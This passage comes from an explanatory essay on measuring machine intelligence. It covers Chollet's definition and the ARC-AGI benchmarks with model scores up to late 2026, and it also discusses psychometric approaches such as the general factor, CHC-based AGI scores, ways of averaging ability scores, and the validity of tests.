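| Slow | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Quick, with built-in knowledge | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

All three end up equally skilled. The slow learner needs to see the same information repeatedly, and each repetition counts as experience until the learner has absorbed it. The third learner's priors and experience add up to the same total as the first's, but it scores lower because its builders left it less to work out.

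### What the formula leaves open

Nobody can compute H, and its value depends on a reference machine, as K does. Chollet's formula also requires choices that Legg and Hutter tried to avoid. Somebody has to decide which tasks are in scope, how much each is worth and what level of skill is enough. Chollet says the skill threshold is subjective, and so is the value of one scope compared with another. He says he is offering a useful definition, not the "one true" definition.

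Another choice is which resources to count. The formula lowers a system's score for using more information but not for using more computing time, so a system could try a billion candidate programs on each task without penalty. Chollet mentions that other versions could include computation, time, energy and risk.

The list of innate human knowledge matters most for building a test. Since nobody can calculate P, Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. For a comparison with people, that means the knowledge people are born with. He takes his list from Core Knowledge, a theory associated with the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, and it covers objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. Chollet acknowledges that psychologists have not settled what is innate. If they added the ability to read facial expressions, for example, puzzles about faces would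 become fair.

### A puzzle, and how it relates to the formula

An ARC puzzle looks a bit like an item from an IQ test. It shows about three pairs of coloured grids, each an input and its output, followed by a new input. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the missing output, and every cell must be correct.

In one puzzle, the input contains a red shape and a blue shape, and in the output the red shape has moved until it touches the blue one. Suppose that in the first pair the red shape moves four cells to the right. Both "move red four cells right" and "move red until it touches blue" fit this pair. If the red shape moves down two cells in the second pair, only the second rule fits both pairs. The test-taker then applies that rule to the new grid. This takes no school knowledge, but it requires seeing a group of red cells as one object that can move and bump into things, which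 is on Chollet's list.

The definition clearly influenced this design. Each puzzle has its own rule, so practice on one shouldn't help much with another. Solvers see only a few examples of each rule, which limits their experience, and the list of priors excludes words and pictures of real things. Chollet also kept some puzzles private so that developers could not write solutions in advance.

People wrote most of the puzzles by hand, and none came from the formula. Chollet had good reason to prefer handwritten puzzles, because a developer could have worked out how a generating program operated and solved all its puzzles at once. The variety of puzzles therefore depends on the imagination of the people who wrote them.

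The formula doesn't determine the score either. An ARC score is the percentage of puzzles solved, and each puzzle counts equally. Nobody measures the system's priors or experience, and Chollet listed the lack of any measure of generalization difficulty among the test's weaknesses. He hoped to estimate this difficulty later from how people did on each puzzle. He also wrote that nobody had established the test's validity, meaning whether ARC scores predict performance on anything else.

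A reader could therefore accept Chollet's definition but reject the ARC puzzles, or the reverse. The definition supports some general rules for writing puzzles, such as making them new, but it can't show that moving a red shape until it touches a blue one is a better test than, say, learning a card game by watching people play.

### "Easy for humans, hard for AI"

Chollet later co-founded ARC Prize, which runs the tests and holds competitions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* describes its design principle as "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI". This excludes PhD-level questions, which most people can't answer, and anything current models already do well. It also excludes tasks that no human can do, even useful ones.

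ARC Prize uses people as the yardstick because the human mind is our only proof that general intelligence is possible. This is a reasonable starting point, and Chollet's argument about scope supports it, since a measure has to favour some tasks and the tasks people do are the ones we understand. But the test can then reveal only where machines fall short of people. A machine that was worse than people at a few things would look the same whether it matched them or far surpassed them at most others.

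Like the questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, tasks chosen because AI fails them are good for finding weak spots but a poor guide to overall ability. If the best model can do 980 of 1,000 tasks that most people find easy, and researchers build a test from the other 20, the model will score 0%. A new model that can do those 20 but fails 100 that the old model could do would score 100%, despite being worse overall. ARC Prize's method of selecting tasks therefore doesn't support its claim that ARC-AGI is the only benchmark that measures progress towards general intelligence.

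In December 2024 Chollet turned the principle into a test for AGI. He said we will know AGI is here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. Unlike a fixed benchmark, this test can't go out of date, and a system can't pass it just by training on a known list of tasks. But it has the same weakness as the rule Morris and colleagues proposed, because failing to find such tasks is good evidence only if people have searched where they are likely to be. A machine could also pass without being able to do things that people find hard but can learn over several years, such as surgery.

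By this standard, AGI had not arrived in late 2026, because researchers could still write questions about coffee mugs that the best models sometimes got wrong.

### The record so far

ARC-AGI has had three versions. The first two use static grids, and the second has harder rules, often with several steps that depend on one another. The third consists of simple games on a 64-by-64 grid with no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

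The table's scores for late-2026 models come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and most of its human scores come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026).

| Version | Human result | Early AI result | GPT-6.2 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 77% for an average online worker | Below 20% until 2024 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
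| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 60% for an average tester | 24% for the 2025 competition winner | 95.8% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Baseline set at 100% | 0.5% at launch | 100% | 97.7% | 99.1% |

The human score of 100% often quoted for all three versions describes groups, not individuals. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two to ten people tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle and at least two solved it. This shows that people can solve the puzzles, but the average person still fails many of them. The best models now score much higher than the average person on both versions with static grids. Ten models released since June 2026 all score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so it can no longer separate the best models. The few puzzles they still miss may be ambiguous.

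The first big jump in scores came in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3-preview scored over 75% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder. Vahdati and colleagues put o3's cost at $4,500 per puzzle. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro reached 90.5% for about $12 per puzzle, a 390-fold drop that they attribute largely to running fewer attempts in parallel. On ARC-AGI-2, a higher score still cost more. Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% for $0.81 per puzzle, and 54% for $31 per puzzle when the company Poetiq added software that made the model check and revise its answers.

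Small open systems caught up quickly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a similar entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. That entry ran for twelve hours on four modest graphics cards with no internet connection.

ARC-AGI-3 is scored differently, by comparing how many actions a system needs on each level with how many a person needs when playing for the first time (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). This is closer to Chollet's definition than a percentage of puzzles solved, because every action gives the player some experience. To set the human figure for each level, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those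 who completed it.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to R&D World. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup, costing $26,098 for the whole run, and 99.9% in another setup, costing $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in a run with the second setup, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

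The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses long histories. This difference had already caused a dispute in July. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the test's software. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that using one standard setup for every company keeps the comparison fair.

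Using the same setup for every model makes comparisons between them fairer, but a person playing the games doesn't forget her reasoning after every move. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, and the choice of setup can change which model leads. By Faisal's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 when both keep their reasoning, but Fable leads 81.2% to 70.3% in the standard setup. Neither Chollet's formula nor any other theory specifies how much of the surrounding software counts as part of the system.

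### A new kind of overfitting

Overfitting normally means a model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones. ARC's private puzzles protect against this, because a model can't memorise what its developers have never seen. Chollet and colleagues think this protection is no longer enough, because models that reason can adapt what they have learned to similar problems. If the private puzzles are similar to the public ones, a model trained on a great deal of public ARC material can do well on the private ones without having seen them.

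Their evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gave the model grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or any colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", the colours ARC uses for those numbers, so it must have learned them during training. Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether Google had trained it on ARC deliberately, or how much the training had raised its score. One could roughly estimate the effect by disguising the private puzzles, for example by replacing the numbers with unfamiliar symbols, and measuring how far the score falls.

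Developers have also gained skill through large amounts of training data, as Chollet warned in 2019 that they could. Vahdati and colleagues report that the winners of the 2025 competition needed hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2. A tiny network called CompressARC, which started from scratch on each puzzle and trained on nothing else, solved 4%. Chollet's formula would also take into account everything the winners' system had learned from the artificial puzzles, so it might well rank CompressARC higher. Developers compete on the ARC score, which can therefore rank systems differently from Chollet's definition of intelligence.

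ARC-AGI-3 doesn't remove this problem. Its score is based on the number of actions, which reflects experience within a game but not what the model knew beforehand. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than a typical successful player, but it had trained on far more text and code than anyone could read. If any of that training helped with the games, Chollet's formula would count it as priors and lower the score.

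### One class of puzzle

Chollet has argued since 2019 that skill at a particular task is not intelligence, and critics say this applies to skill at ARC too. Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud argued in 2025, after o3's success, that ARC puzzles are a very specific type of problem. A system can solve them by trying huge numbers of combinations of known operations, such as "rotate" or "fill", and keeping one that fits the examples. Most problems outside the test have no ready-made list of operations and no way to check an answer in advance. For example, a doctor can't try a thousand treatments on a patient to find one that works.

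This is a strong objection to the first two versions. Chollet himself had suggested solving ARC by generating candidate programs and testing them on the examples, though he thought building a good enough set of operations would be a real advance. He also warned that ARC might have shortcuts that don't require intelligence, as chess did.

The third version partly answers it. A player has to act to find out what happens, and every action counts against the score, so blind trial and error does badly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that the games make the same demands as real tasks, namely novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. That seems broadly true, but ARC Prize also accepts that the games are narrow in scope, that the same action always has the same effect, and that each game has a fixed goal. Real tasks often have a wider scope, actions whose effects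 vary, and goals that change, as when a client asks for a "friendlier" website and changes her mind after seeing it.

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 but completed only about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5.6 Sol had a low ARC score, partly because of the setup, but solved a famous problem in mathematics. These results make it hard to treat an ARC score as a measure of general ability, though two models are too few to establish that ARC scores predict nothing.

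ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By ARC Prize's own measure, GPT-6 Astra learned these games more efficiently than people did. ARC Prize still declined to call the model an AGI, and said it had warned from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI. This is consistent, because the definition covers every human skill and the games test only a small sample of them.

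ARC Prize is working on a fourth version, which Faisal says it plans to release in early 2027. The new version will test whether systems can invent ideas instead of applying known ones. Most people find it hard to invent ideas, so the designers will have to either find kinds of invention that most people find easy or drop the rule that the tasks should be easy for humans.

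## Borrowing from human testing: IQ batteries, ability theories and validity

Psychologists have tested human intelligence for more than a century without agreeing on what it is. They defend their tests with data on how scores correlate with one another and with how people do in life. If such data can justify an IQ test without a theory of intelligence, perhaps similar data can justify a test of machines.

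### Why psychologists trust their tests

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is probably better than average at rotating shapes in her head. Later researchers found the same pattern across many populations and kinds of test, as Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

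The general factor, or g, accounts statistically for these scores rising and falling together. Roughly, researchers give many people the same tests, calculate the correlation between each pair of tests, and find the weighted total that captures the most variance, a measure of how much people's scores differ. If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.4, this total captures (1 + 9 × 0.4)/10, or 46%, of the variance, compared with only 10% if the tests were uncorrelated. In human test batteries, it typically captures 40% to 60%.

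Two other findings make g useful. Batteries that psychologists built independently yield g scores that correlate above 0.95, so the exact choice of tests hardly matters. People with higher g also tend to do better at school and at work, and to be healthier. A psychologist can therefore defend a number-series question on the grounds that people who get it right also tend to do well on other tests and in their jobs, without claiming that intelligence consists in completing number series.

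Psychologists still disagree about what g is. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations between test scores could arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated processes and each test uses a random half of them. Any two tests will share about 25 of their 50 processes, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5.

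For testing people, it may not matter who is right, because the scores predict how people do either way. It matters more for testing machines, because if g is only a summary of how abilities correlate in people, we can't assume that the same abilities correlate in a computer program.

### Giving machines the same tests

Bringsjord and Schimanski, who proposed Psychometric AI in 2003, thought that psychometrics, the branch of psychology that builds mental tests, had already found a way to measure intelligence. AI researchers were overlooking it, in their view, and could simply adopt it. *A Note on Chances and Limitations of Psychometric AI* (Besold, 2014) distinguishes two versions of their proposal. The first requires a machine to excel at intelligence tests alone, while the second requires only solid performance, but on tests of every other mental ability as well.

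Besold sees two advantages in this that the Turing test lacks. The result is a number, so researchers can compare systems and track progress, and the average human score provides a natural target.

Besold's main objection is that the tests measure correlates of intelligence, not intelligence itself. Grip strength, similarly, is a good indicator of an old person's general health because many illnesses weaken the muscles, but a strong grip does not make a mechanical clamp healthy. A machine that beat people on every available test would show only that it was better at the tested tasks. He adds that even someone who cares only about behaviour should hesitate, since the battery might have missed some aspect of intelligence.

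The first part of this objection also applies to human tests, which measure only correlates. Evidence that the correlations hold justifies using those tests anyway. So the objection doesn't rule out testing machines this way, but someone has to check the correlations again for machines.

The correlations did not hold for Sanghi and Dowe's program, which did well on IQ tests but not at other tasks. A very simple program can answer some IQ questions, such as Besold and colleagues' example of continuing the series 3, 7, 15, 31, 63. It could assume that each number is *a* times the previous one plus *b*. The first three numbers give 3*a* + *b* = 7 and 7*a* + *b* = 15, so *a* is 2 and *b* is 1. This rule fits the rest of the series and gives 127 as the next number.

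In 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to let experts compile an IQ test for their systems. In the hardest version of the challenge, the test would stay secret so that programmers could not prepare for it. Secrecy would defeat a program written for known questions, but it would be less effective against one written for known *types* of question, such as number series.

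### Six reasons for doubt

Besold and colleagues give six reasons why tests that work for people may not work for machines. Some cast doubt on whether passing such a test is necessary for intelligence, some on whether it is sufficient, and some on both.

| Feature of human tests | Problem with machines | What it puts in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| They take people as the model of intelligence | They may not suit other kinds of intelligence | Both |
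| They use a particular format, often with instructions in words and no feedback | A machine may fail because of the format | Necessity |
| They have special versions, such as those for children | Somebody has to decide what belongs in a version for machines | Both |
| They compare each person with a population | No population of machines has a meaningful average | Both |
| Practice helps people only a little | Developers can build a system just for the test | Sufficiency |
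| They combine many abilities | Nobody knows which abilities go together in machines, or how much each should count | Both |

The argument about format is weaker than it was in 2015, because language models can now follow written instructions. But the dispute over the software settings for ARC-AGI-3 showed that it still applies.

The argument about populations is still strong. Psychologists set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. Besold and colleagues ask what it would mean for a machine to score 524, about 28 standard deviations above the human average and far above anyone whose score helped set the scale. Scoring machines against one another would not solve the problem. Hundreds of language models now exist, but a company could raise the "IQ" of every other model by releasing a hundred bad ones.

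The last argument matters most for any broad battery. In people, faster reactions correlate with higher intelligence, so reaction time is a useful part of some batteries. But fast reactions are not a sign of intelligence in machines, since even an electronic doorbell reacts faster than any person.

In 2014, Besold still thought that a human-level system would eventually have to do well on psychometric tests. A year later, he and his co-authors doubted even that, partly because of people like Stephen Hawking. A test can work well for most minds but give the wrong result for an unusual one, and all machines are unusual by human standards.

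### Ten abilities and a total

*A Definition of AGI* is the most developed recent attempt to borrow from human testing. It compares AI with a well-educated adult and adapts its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. CHC arranges human abilities in three levels, with general ability (g) at the top, broad abilities such as memory and visual processing below it, and narrow ones such as remembering a story at the bottom. Psychologists derived this structure from a century of test results, and most major IQ tests now follow it.

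This gives the list a better basis than the one in the AGI Roadmap, whose compilers called their approach intuitive. Each of the ten broad abilities is worth up to 10 points, for a maximum total of 100.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
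| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Other writers quote a total of 58% for GPT-5, which is slightly higher than the sum of these scores. Models have improved a lot since GPT-5, and those of late 2026 would probably do better at on-the-spot reasoning, including puzzles like those in ARC-AGI. They can't gain anything in mathematics, where GPT-5 already has all 10 points. The mathematics scale stops at calculus, so a system that proves famous conjectures scores the same as a good student. This limit makes sense in a test of whether machines have reached human level, but it means the total doesn't show how far they have passed it.

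The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage because it could not retain what it had learned from one conversation to the next. Users can partly get around this by pasting everything relevant into a long prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can make a system seem more general than it is.

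CHC theory suggests which abilities to test but doesn't determine how many points each should get. The paper weights them equally to favour breadth, and says that other weights could be reasonable. The smaller weights look odder, since planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly. A tester could check the pointer skill by asking the system to draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds. Simple reaction time is also worth one point, though a device as simple as a doorbell does very well at it.

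Even equal weights do not give abilities equal influence. Suppose the leading models all score 9 or 10 for general knowledge but anywhere from 0 to 10 for memory storage. Memory will then largely determine their ranking. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) also points out that putting two scores on the same scale doesn't make a point on one worth the same as a point on the other. Nobody has shown that going from 4 to 5 in auditory processing is as big an improvement as going from 4 to 5 in reasoning.

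### Which average?

Adding up the points amounts to taking the arithmetic mean, so a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another. *A Definition of AGI* itself gives the example of a system that scores 90% overall but has no long-term memory storage, a form of amnesia that would severely limit what it could do.

Other averages fall further when an ability is weak. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. The table gives all three averages for a system that scores 100 on nine abilities.

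| Score on the tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95 | 93.3 | 90.9 |
| 10 | 91 | 79.4 | 52.6 |
| 1 | 90.1 | 63.1 | 9.2 |
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

A system with one ability at zero is therefore either nine tenths of the way to AGI or nowhere, depending on the average.

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati avoids choosing a single average by combining a whole range of them. All three belong to the family

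M_p = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p)/10)^(1/p),

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and −1 the harmonic mean, and the formula approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. Fourati calculates M_p for values of *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results. GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%.

He supports the lower figures by comparing them with scores on hard benchmarks. GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which is close to 7%. These matches are weak evidence because the two models are compared on different benchmarks, and there are so many benchmarks that some would match almost any score.

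The new measure also involves free choices, including the range of *p* and how to handle zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a floor equivalent to a millionth of full marks and reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. With a floor of a thousandth, the same formula and scores give about 31%, and no theory determines how small the floor should be.

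Each ability's score is also an average. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning combines five narrower scores, one of which is zero. Fourati calculates that a geometric mean would reduce it to 19%, or to 5% if the five scores were weighted equally. He concludes that even 24% is optimistic. One could equally conclude that strict averages are sensitive to how finely abilities are divided, because a finer division makes a zero more likely.

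A stricter average isn't always better, either. A deaf professor might get full marks on nine of the ten abilities and zero on auditory processing. Her arithmetic mean would be 90% and her geometric mean 0%, and the second figure is absurd. A low score seems much more reasonable for a system that can't remember anything new, because a person can do most intellectual work without hearing but very little without forming memories. A good measure would have to reflect which abilities the others depend on, and a single formula applied to all ten can't do that.

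### Google DeepMind's list

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, lists ten abilities drawn from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The paper does not calculate a total score, so it avoids the problem of averaging across abilities.

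Human psychology evidently narrows the choice of abilities without settling it, since the two lists both come from research on human minds but overlap less than one might expect. *A Definition of AGI* lists mathematics and speed separately, and together they count for a fifth of the total. DeepMind's list includes neither as a separate ability. DeepMind leaves speed out because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but still recommends measuring it. Only DeepMind lists attention and metacognition separately.

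DeepMind wants to compare machines with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. People and machines would do the same tasks under the same conditions, and each system would get a percentile for each of ten abilities. The tasks should be private, so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party should check them. DeepMind describes three imaginary systems as examples. One is below the human median on some abilities, one is above the median on all of them, and one outperforms the whole sample on every ability.

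Most people would not score above the median on all ten abilities. If the abilities were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, about one in 11 would. This standard for "human level" may be right for a machine meant to do anything people can do, but it is not what people usually mean by an ordinary human mind.

Much of the battery did not exist when DeepMind published the list. DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five abilities with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The prizes are a useful way to get more tests, but someone then has to show that a test of metacognition, for example, measures metacognition.

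### What it takes to validate a test

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of test validity. A driving test, for example, has *content validity* if its tasks cover all the important parts of driving, such as parking, junctions and motorways. It has *criterion validity* if its results agree with an outside standard, for example if people who pass have fewer accidents. It has *construct validity* if it measures driving skill rather than, say, familiarity with the streets around the test centre. Evidence of content and criterion validity helps establish construct validity.

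Another kind of validity is *face validity*, which means that a test appears to measure what it is meant to measure. The coffee test has high face validity. People who choose tasks by intuition are judging face validity, which psychologists regard as only a starting point.

For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable language-model benchmark. Only about 41% of these benchmarks came with a definition of what they measure that experts broadly agree on.

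About 12% of the benchmarks took all their questions from conveniently available sources, and another 27% took some of them that way. This can distort results in ways that are easy to miss. For example, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model that does well on the exam may still struggle with the same problems when the numbers are large.

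Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and some of that evidence was little more than an argument that the tasks were realistic. About a third compared models with people. Just 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty, so readers of the rest couldn't tell whether a small lead was due to luck.

These figures are somewhat uncertain, since pairs of reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately. They also cover papers only up to 2024, and practice may have improved since then. But they suggest that benchmark builders have mostly not done the work that made human tests credible, even the parts they could have done without a theory of intelligence, such as checking a benchmark against an outside standard.

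### Do AI models have a general factor?

Researchers can treat each AI model as a person and each benchmark as a test, then check whether scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, as people's test scores do. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did this in 2024 with 591 models and 12 tests and found a strong general factor. It accounted for 65.6% of the variance, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

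Both figures are higher than the 40% to 60% typical of people, but this doesn't show that machine intelligence is more general than human intelligence. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so scores on different tests can correlate simply because the sample includes both older and newer models. Similarly, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary among children aged 4 to 14, because older children have bigger feet and know more words.

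Krakauer tried to remove this effect. Among 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90% of the variance, and it still accounted for 77% after he subtracted the average improvement over time. Release dates therefore explain only part of the pattern. Most models also learn from much the same internet text, and developers work to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Either could produce a general factor without any general ability, as Thomson's overlapping processes could in people.

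Ilić and Gignac preferred the term general *achievement*. Psychologists distinguish people's accumulated knowledge from their ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and the models' factor looked more like accumulated knowledge. This fits Chollet's complaint that developers can produce skill by supplying training data.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. On the five benchmarks, its share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% for those released in the following six months. On four of the benchmarks, it fell further, to 64%, after models that reason at length before answering arrived. He thinks developers had all been following the same approach, building larger models, and then began to specialise.

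The figures of 92% and 77% come from seven models each, and the 64% from only four, which is too few for a statistical test, as Krakauer acknowledges. His idea is plausible, but a few unusual models could have produced the same decline.

His evidence that models trade one ability for another is also weaker than it looks. After he removed the general factor, seven of the ten remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. But removing a factor that weights five benchmarks almost equally leaves five remainders that must add up to about zero for each model, so if one is high, others have to be low. With five benchmarks that vary equally, this alone produces an average correlation of −0.25. Some pairs may still reveal a real trade-off, such as school arithmetic and graduate-level science, which had a remaining correlation of −0.80.

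Factor studies help to tell whether ten tasks test different things or the same thing, a problem that Laird and colleagues could not solve. If one factor accounts for 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks, they overlap a lot, and an eleventh of the same kind would add little. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* draws this conclusion and uses it to argue for different kinds of test.

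But a factor describes only differences between the systems in the sample. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage. If every model in a study did, memory storage could not affect any correlation. Nor could a benchmark on which every model gets full marks. So a general factor can help to determine which of two models is more capable, but it can't show whether either has reached human level, because it doesn't reflect abilities that all the models lack.

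### When results carry over to new tasks

Intelligence tests are useful because their results help predict performance on tasks that are not on the test. Reynolds (July 2026) examines when a benchmark result supports a similar conclusion about tasks outside the benchmark. His main point is that combining two well-supported steps does not always produce a well-supported argument.

Suppose that a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant documents. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos drafted by a product based on the model. Both results could be accurate and a fifth of the checked memos could still be seriously wrong, because the product has to find the documents itself and might miss an important case. Neither study would detect this problem, since the benchmark supplied the documents and the lawyers were looking only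 for invented citations.

Something similar can happen even when two studies are about the same thing. If the best models make errors that are harder to spot, lawyers will catch a smaller share of those models' errors than an average catch rate suggests.

Reynolds applies this to testing AI with CHC theory. The theory can help researchers choose a varied set of tasks, and they can then look for factors in the scores, interpret the factors as abilities, and use them to predict how a system will do at something else. Each step needs its own evidence. The century of research behind CHC theory supports all of these steps for people, but for machines it directly supports only the choice of tasks.

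He cites a study by Jung and colleagues (2026) that shows how the later steps can fail. They gave language models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure people's attitudes, and the results correlated much as they do in people. Models that scored higher for sexism, for example, also tended to score higher for racism. But the questionnaire rankings didn't match how the models behaved in corresponding practical tasks, and for sexism and racism the order was reversed. The questionnaires measured attitudes rather than abilities, and a model may find it easier to describe an attitude it lacks than to solve a problem beyond its ability. Still, the human pattern of correlations appeared in the models without the predictive power that normally comes with it.

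A model that passes tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning may have a general ability, or it may depend on something that all four tests share, such as short, self-contained questions in a familiar format. Both explanations fit the scores equally well, and adding more subjects doesn't show which is correct. To find out, researchers have to change the suspected feature, for example by giving the model a task that lasts a week and has no clear instructions.

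### Data in place of a theory

Psychologists managed without an agreed theory of intelligence because their data partly made up for the lack of one. They found that the exact choice of tests mattered little, and they could check scores against outcomes. Researchers could collect the same kind of data for machines. They could build two batteries independently and see whether both rank models in the same order, then check whether the scores predict how models, including those released after the study, do on new tasks. A battery that kept passing these checks would deserve more trust than a list of tasks that only looked right. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) suggests in its subtitle a more radical step, from intelligence to generality, but a measure of generality would need the same checks.

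Data of this kind would be a weak constraint that could rule out a benchmark that predicts nothing or duplicates another. It would also go out of date sooner than the human data. Human brains have changed little since 1904, but the design of AI models can change within a year, and a correlation found in one generation of models may not hold in the next.

Researchers would also have to decide what the scores should predict. This matters less with people, because the same g scores predict success at school, at work and in many other areas. Machines can succeed in one area and fail in another, so the best battery depends on which outcome it is meant to predict. The battery that best predicts which models will prove new theorems might give little weight to vision, while the one that best predicts success in freelance design would give it a lot. Researchers can use data to find the best weights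 for each purpose, but not to decide which purpose is the better test of intelligence.

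## Can intuition be trusted on one side only?

Since data can't settle which outcome matters for intelligence, people still rely on intuition both when they choose tasks and when they approve a measure, and anyone who trusts it in only one of these places seems inconsistent. The argument goes as follows:

1. No accepted theory of intelligence determines which tasks a test should include.
2. People who choose tasks therefore rely on judgements about cases, such as the judgement that making coffee in a strange kitchen takes general intelligence.
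3. No accepted theory determines which formal measure is correct either.
4. People therefore accept a measure because its principles seem right, or because it ranks particular agents in an order that seems right.
5. Both of these are intuitions, since neither comes from a theory or a measurement.
6. So anyone who rejects the tasks because they rest on intuition, and then accepts the measure, trusts intuition in one place and rejects it in another.

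Tasks and measures may not be equally good, but anyone who treats them differently needs a better reason than "that one is only intuition". One such reason for rejecting a list of tasks is that developers can train on it.

Legg and Hutter come close to the position that the argument attacks. They point out that remembering digits and doing sums once seemed to be hallmarks of intelligence and are now trivial for a machine, and they complain that the mix of problems in an ordinary intelligence test reflects its makers' culture and values. They defend their own measure by saying that they formalised a mainstream informal definition step by step, so the result is valid as long as that definition is reasonable. Whether it is reasonable is a matter of intuition. Their main complaint about ordinary tests is bias, so they don't strictly contradict themselves. But they argue for Occam's razor partly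 on the grounds that IQ tests count the simplest continuation of a series as correct, so their formula gets some of its support from the judgement of people who write test questions.

Legg and Hutter also use imaginary cases to reject other definitions. Some researchers define intelligence as the efficient use of limited resources. Legg and Hutter reply that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent because its brain was smaller. Yet they respond to Block's lookup machine by saying they don't care how a machine works inside if it performs well. They could have said the same about the rat, without appealing to what anyone would call intelligent.

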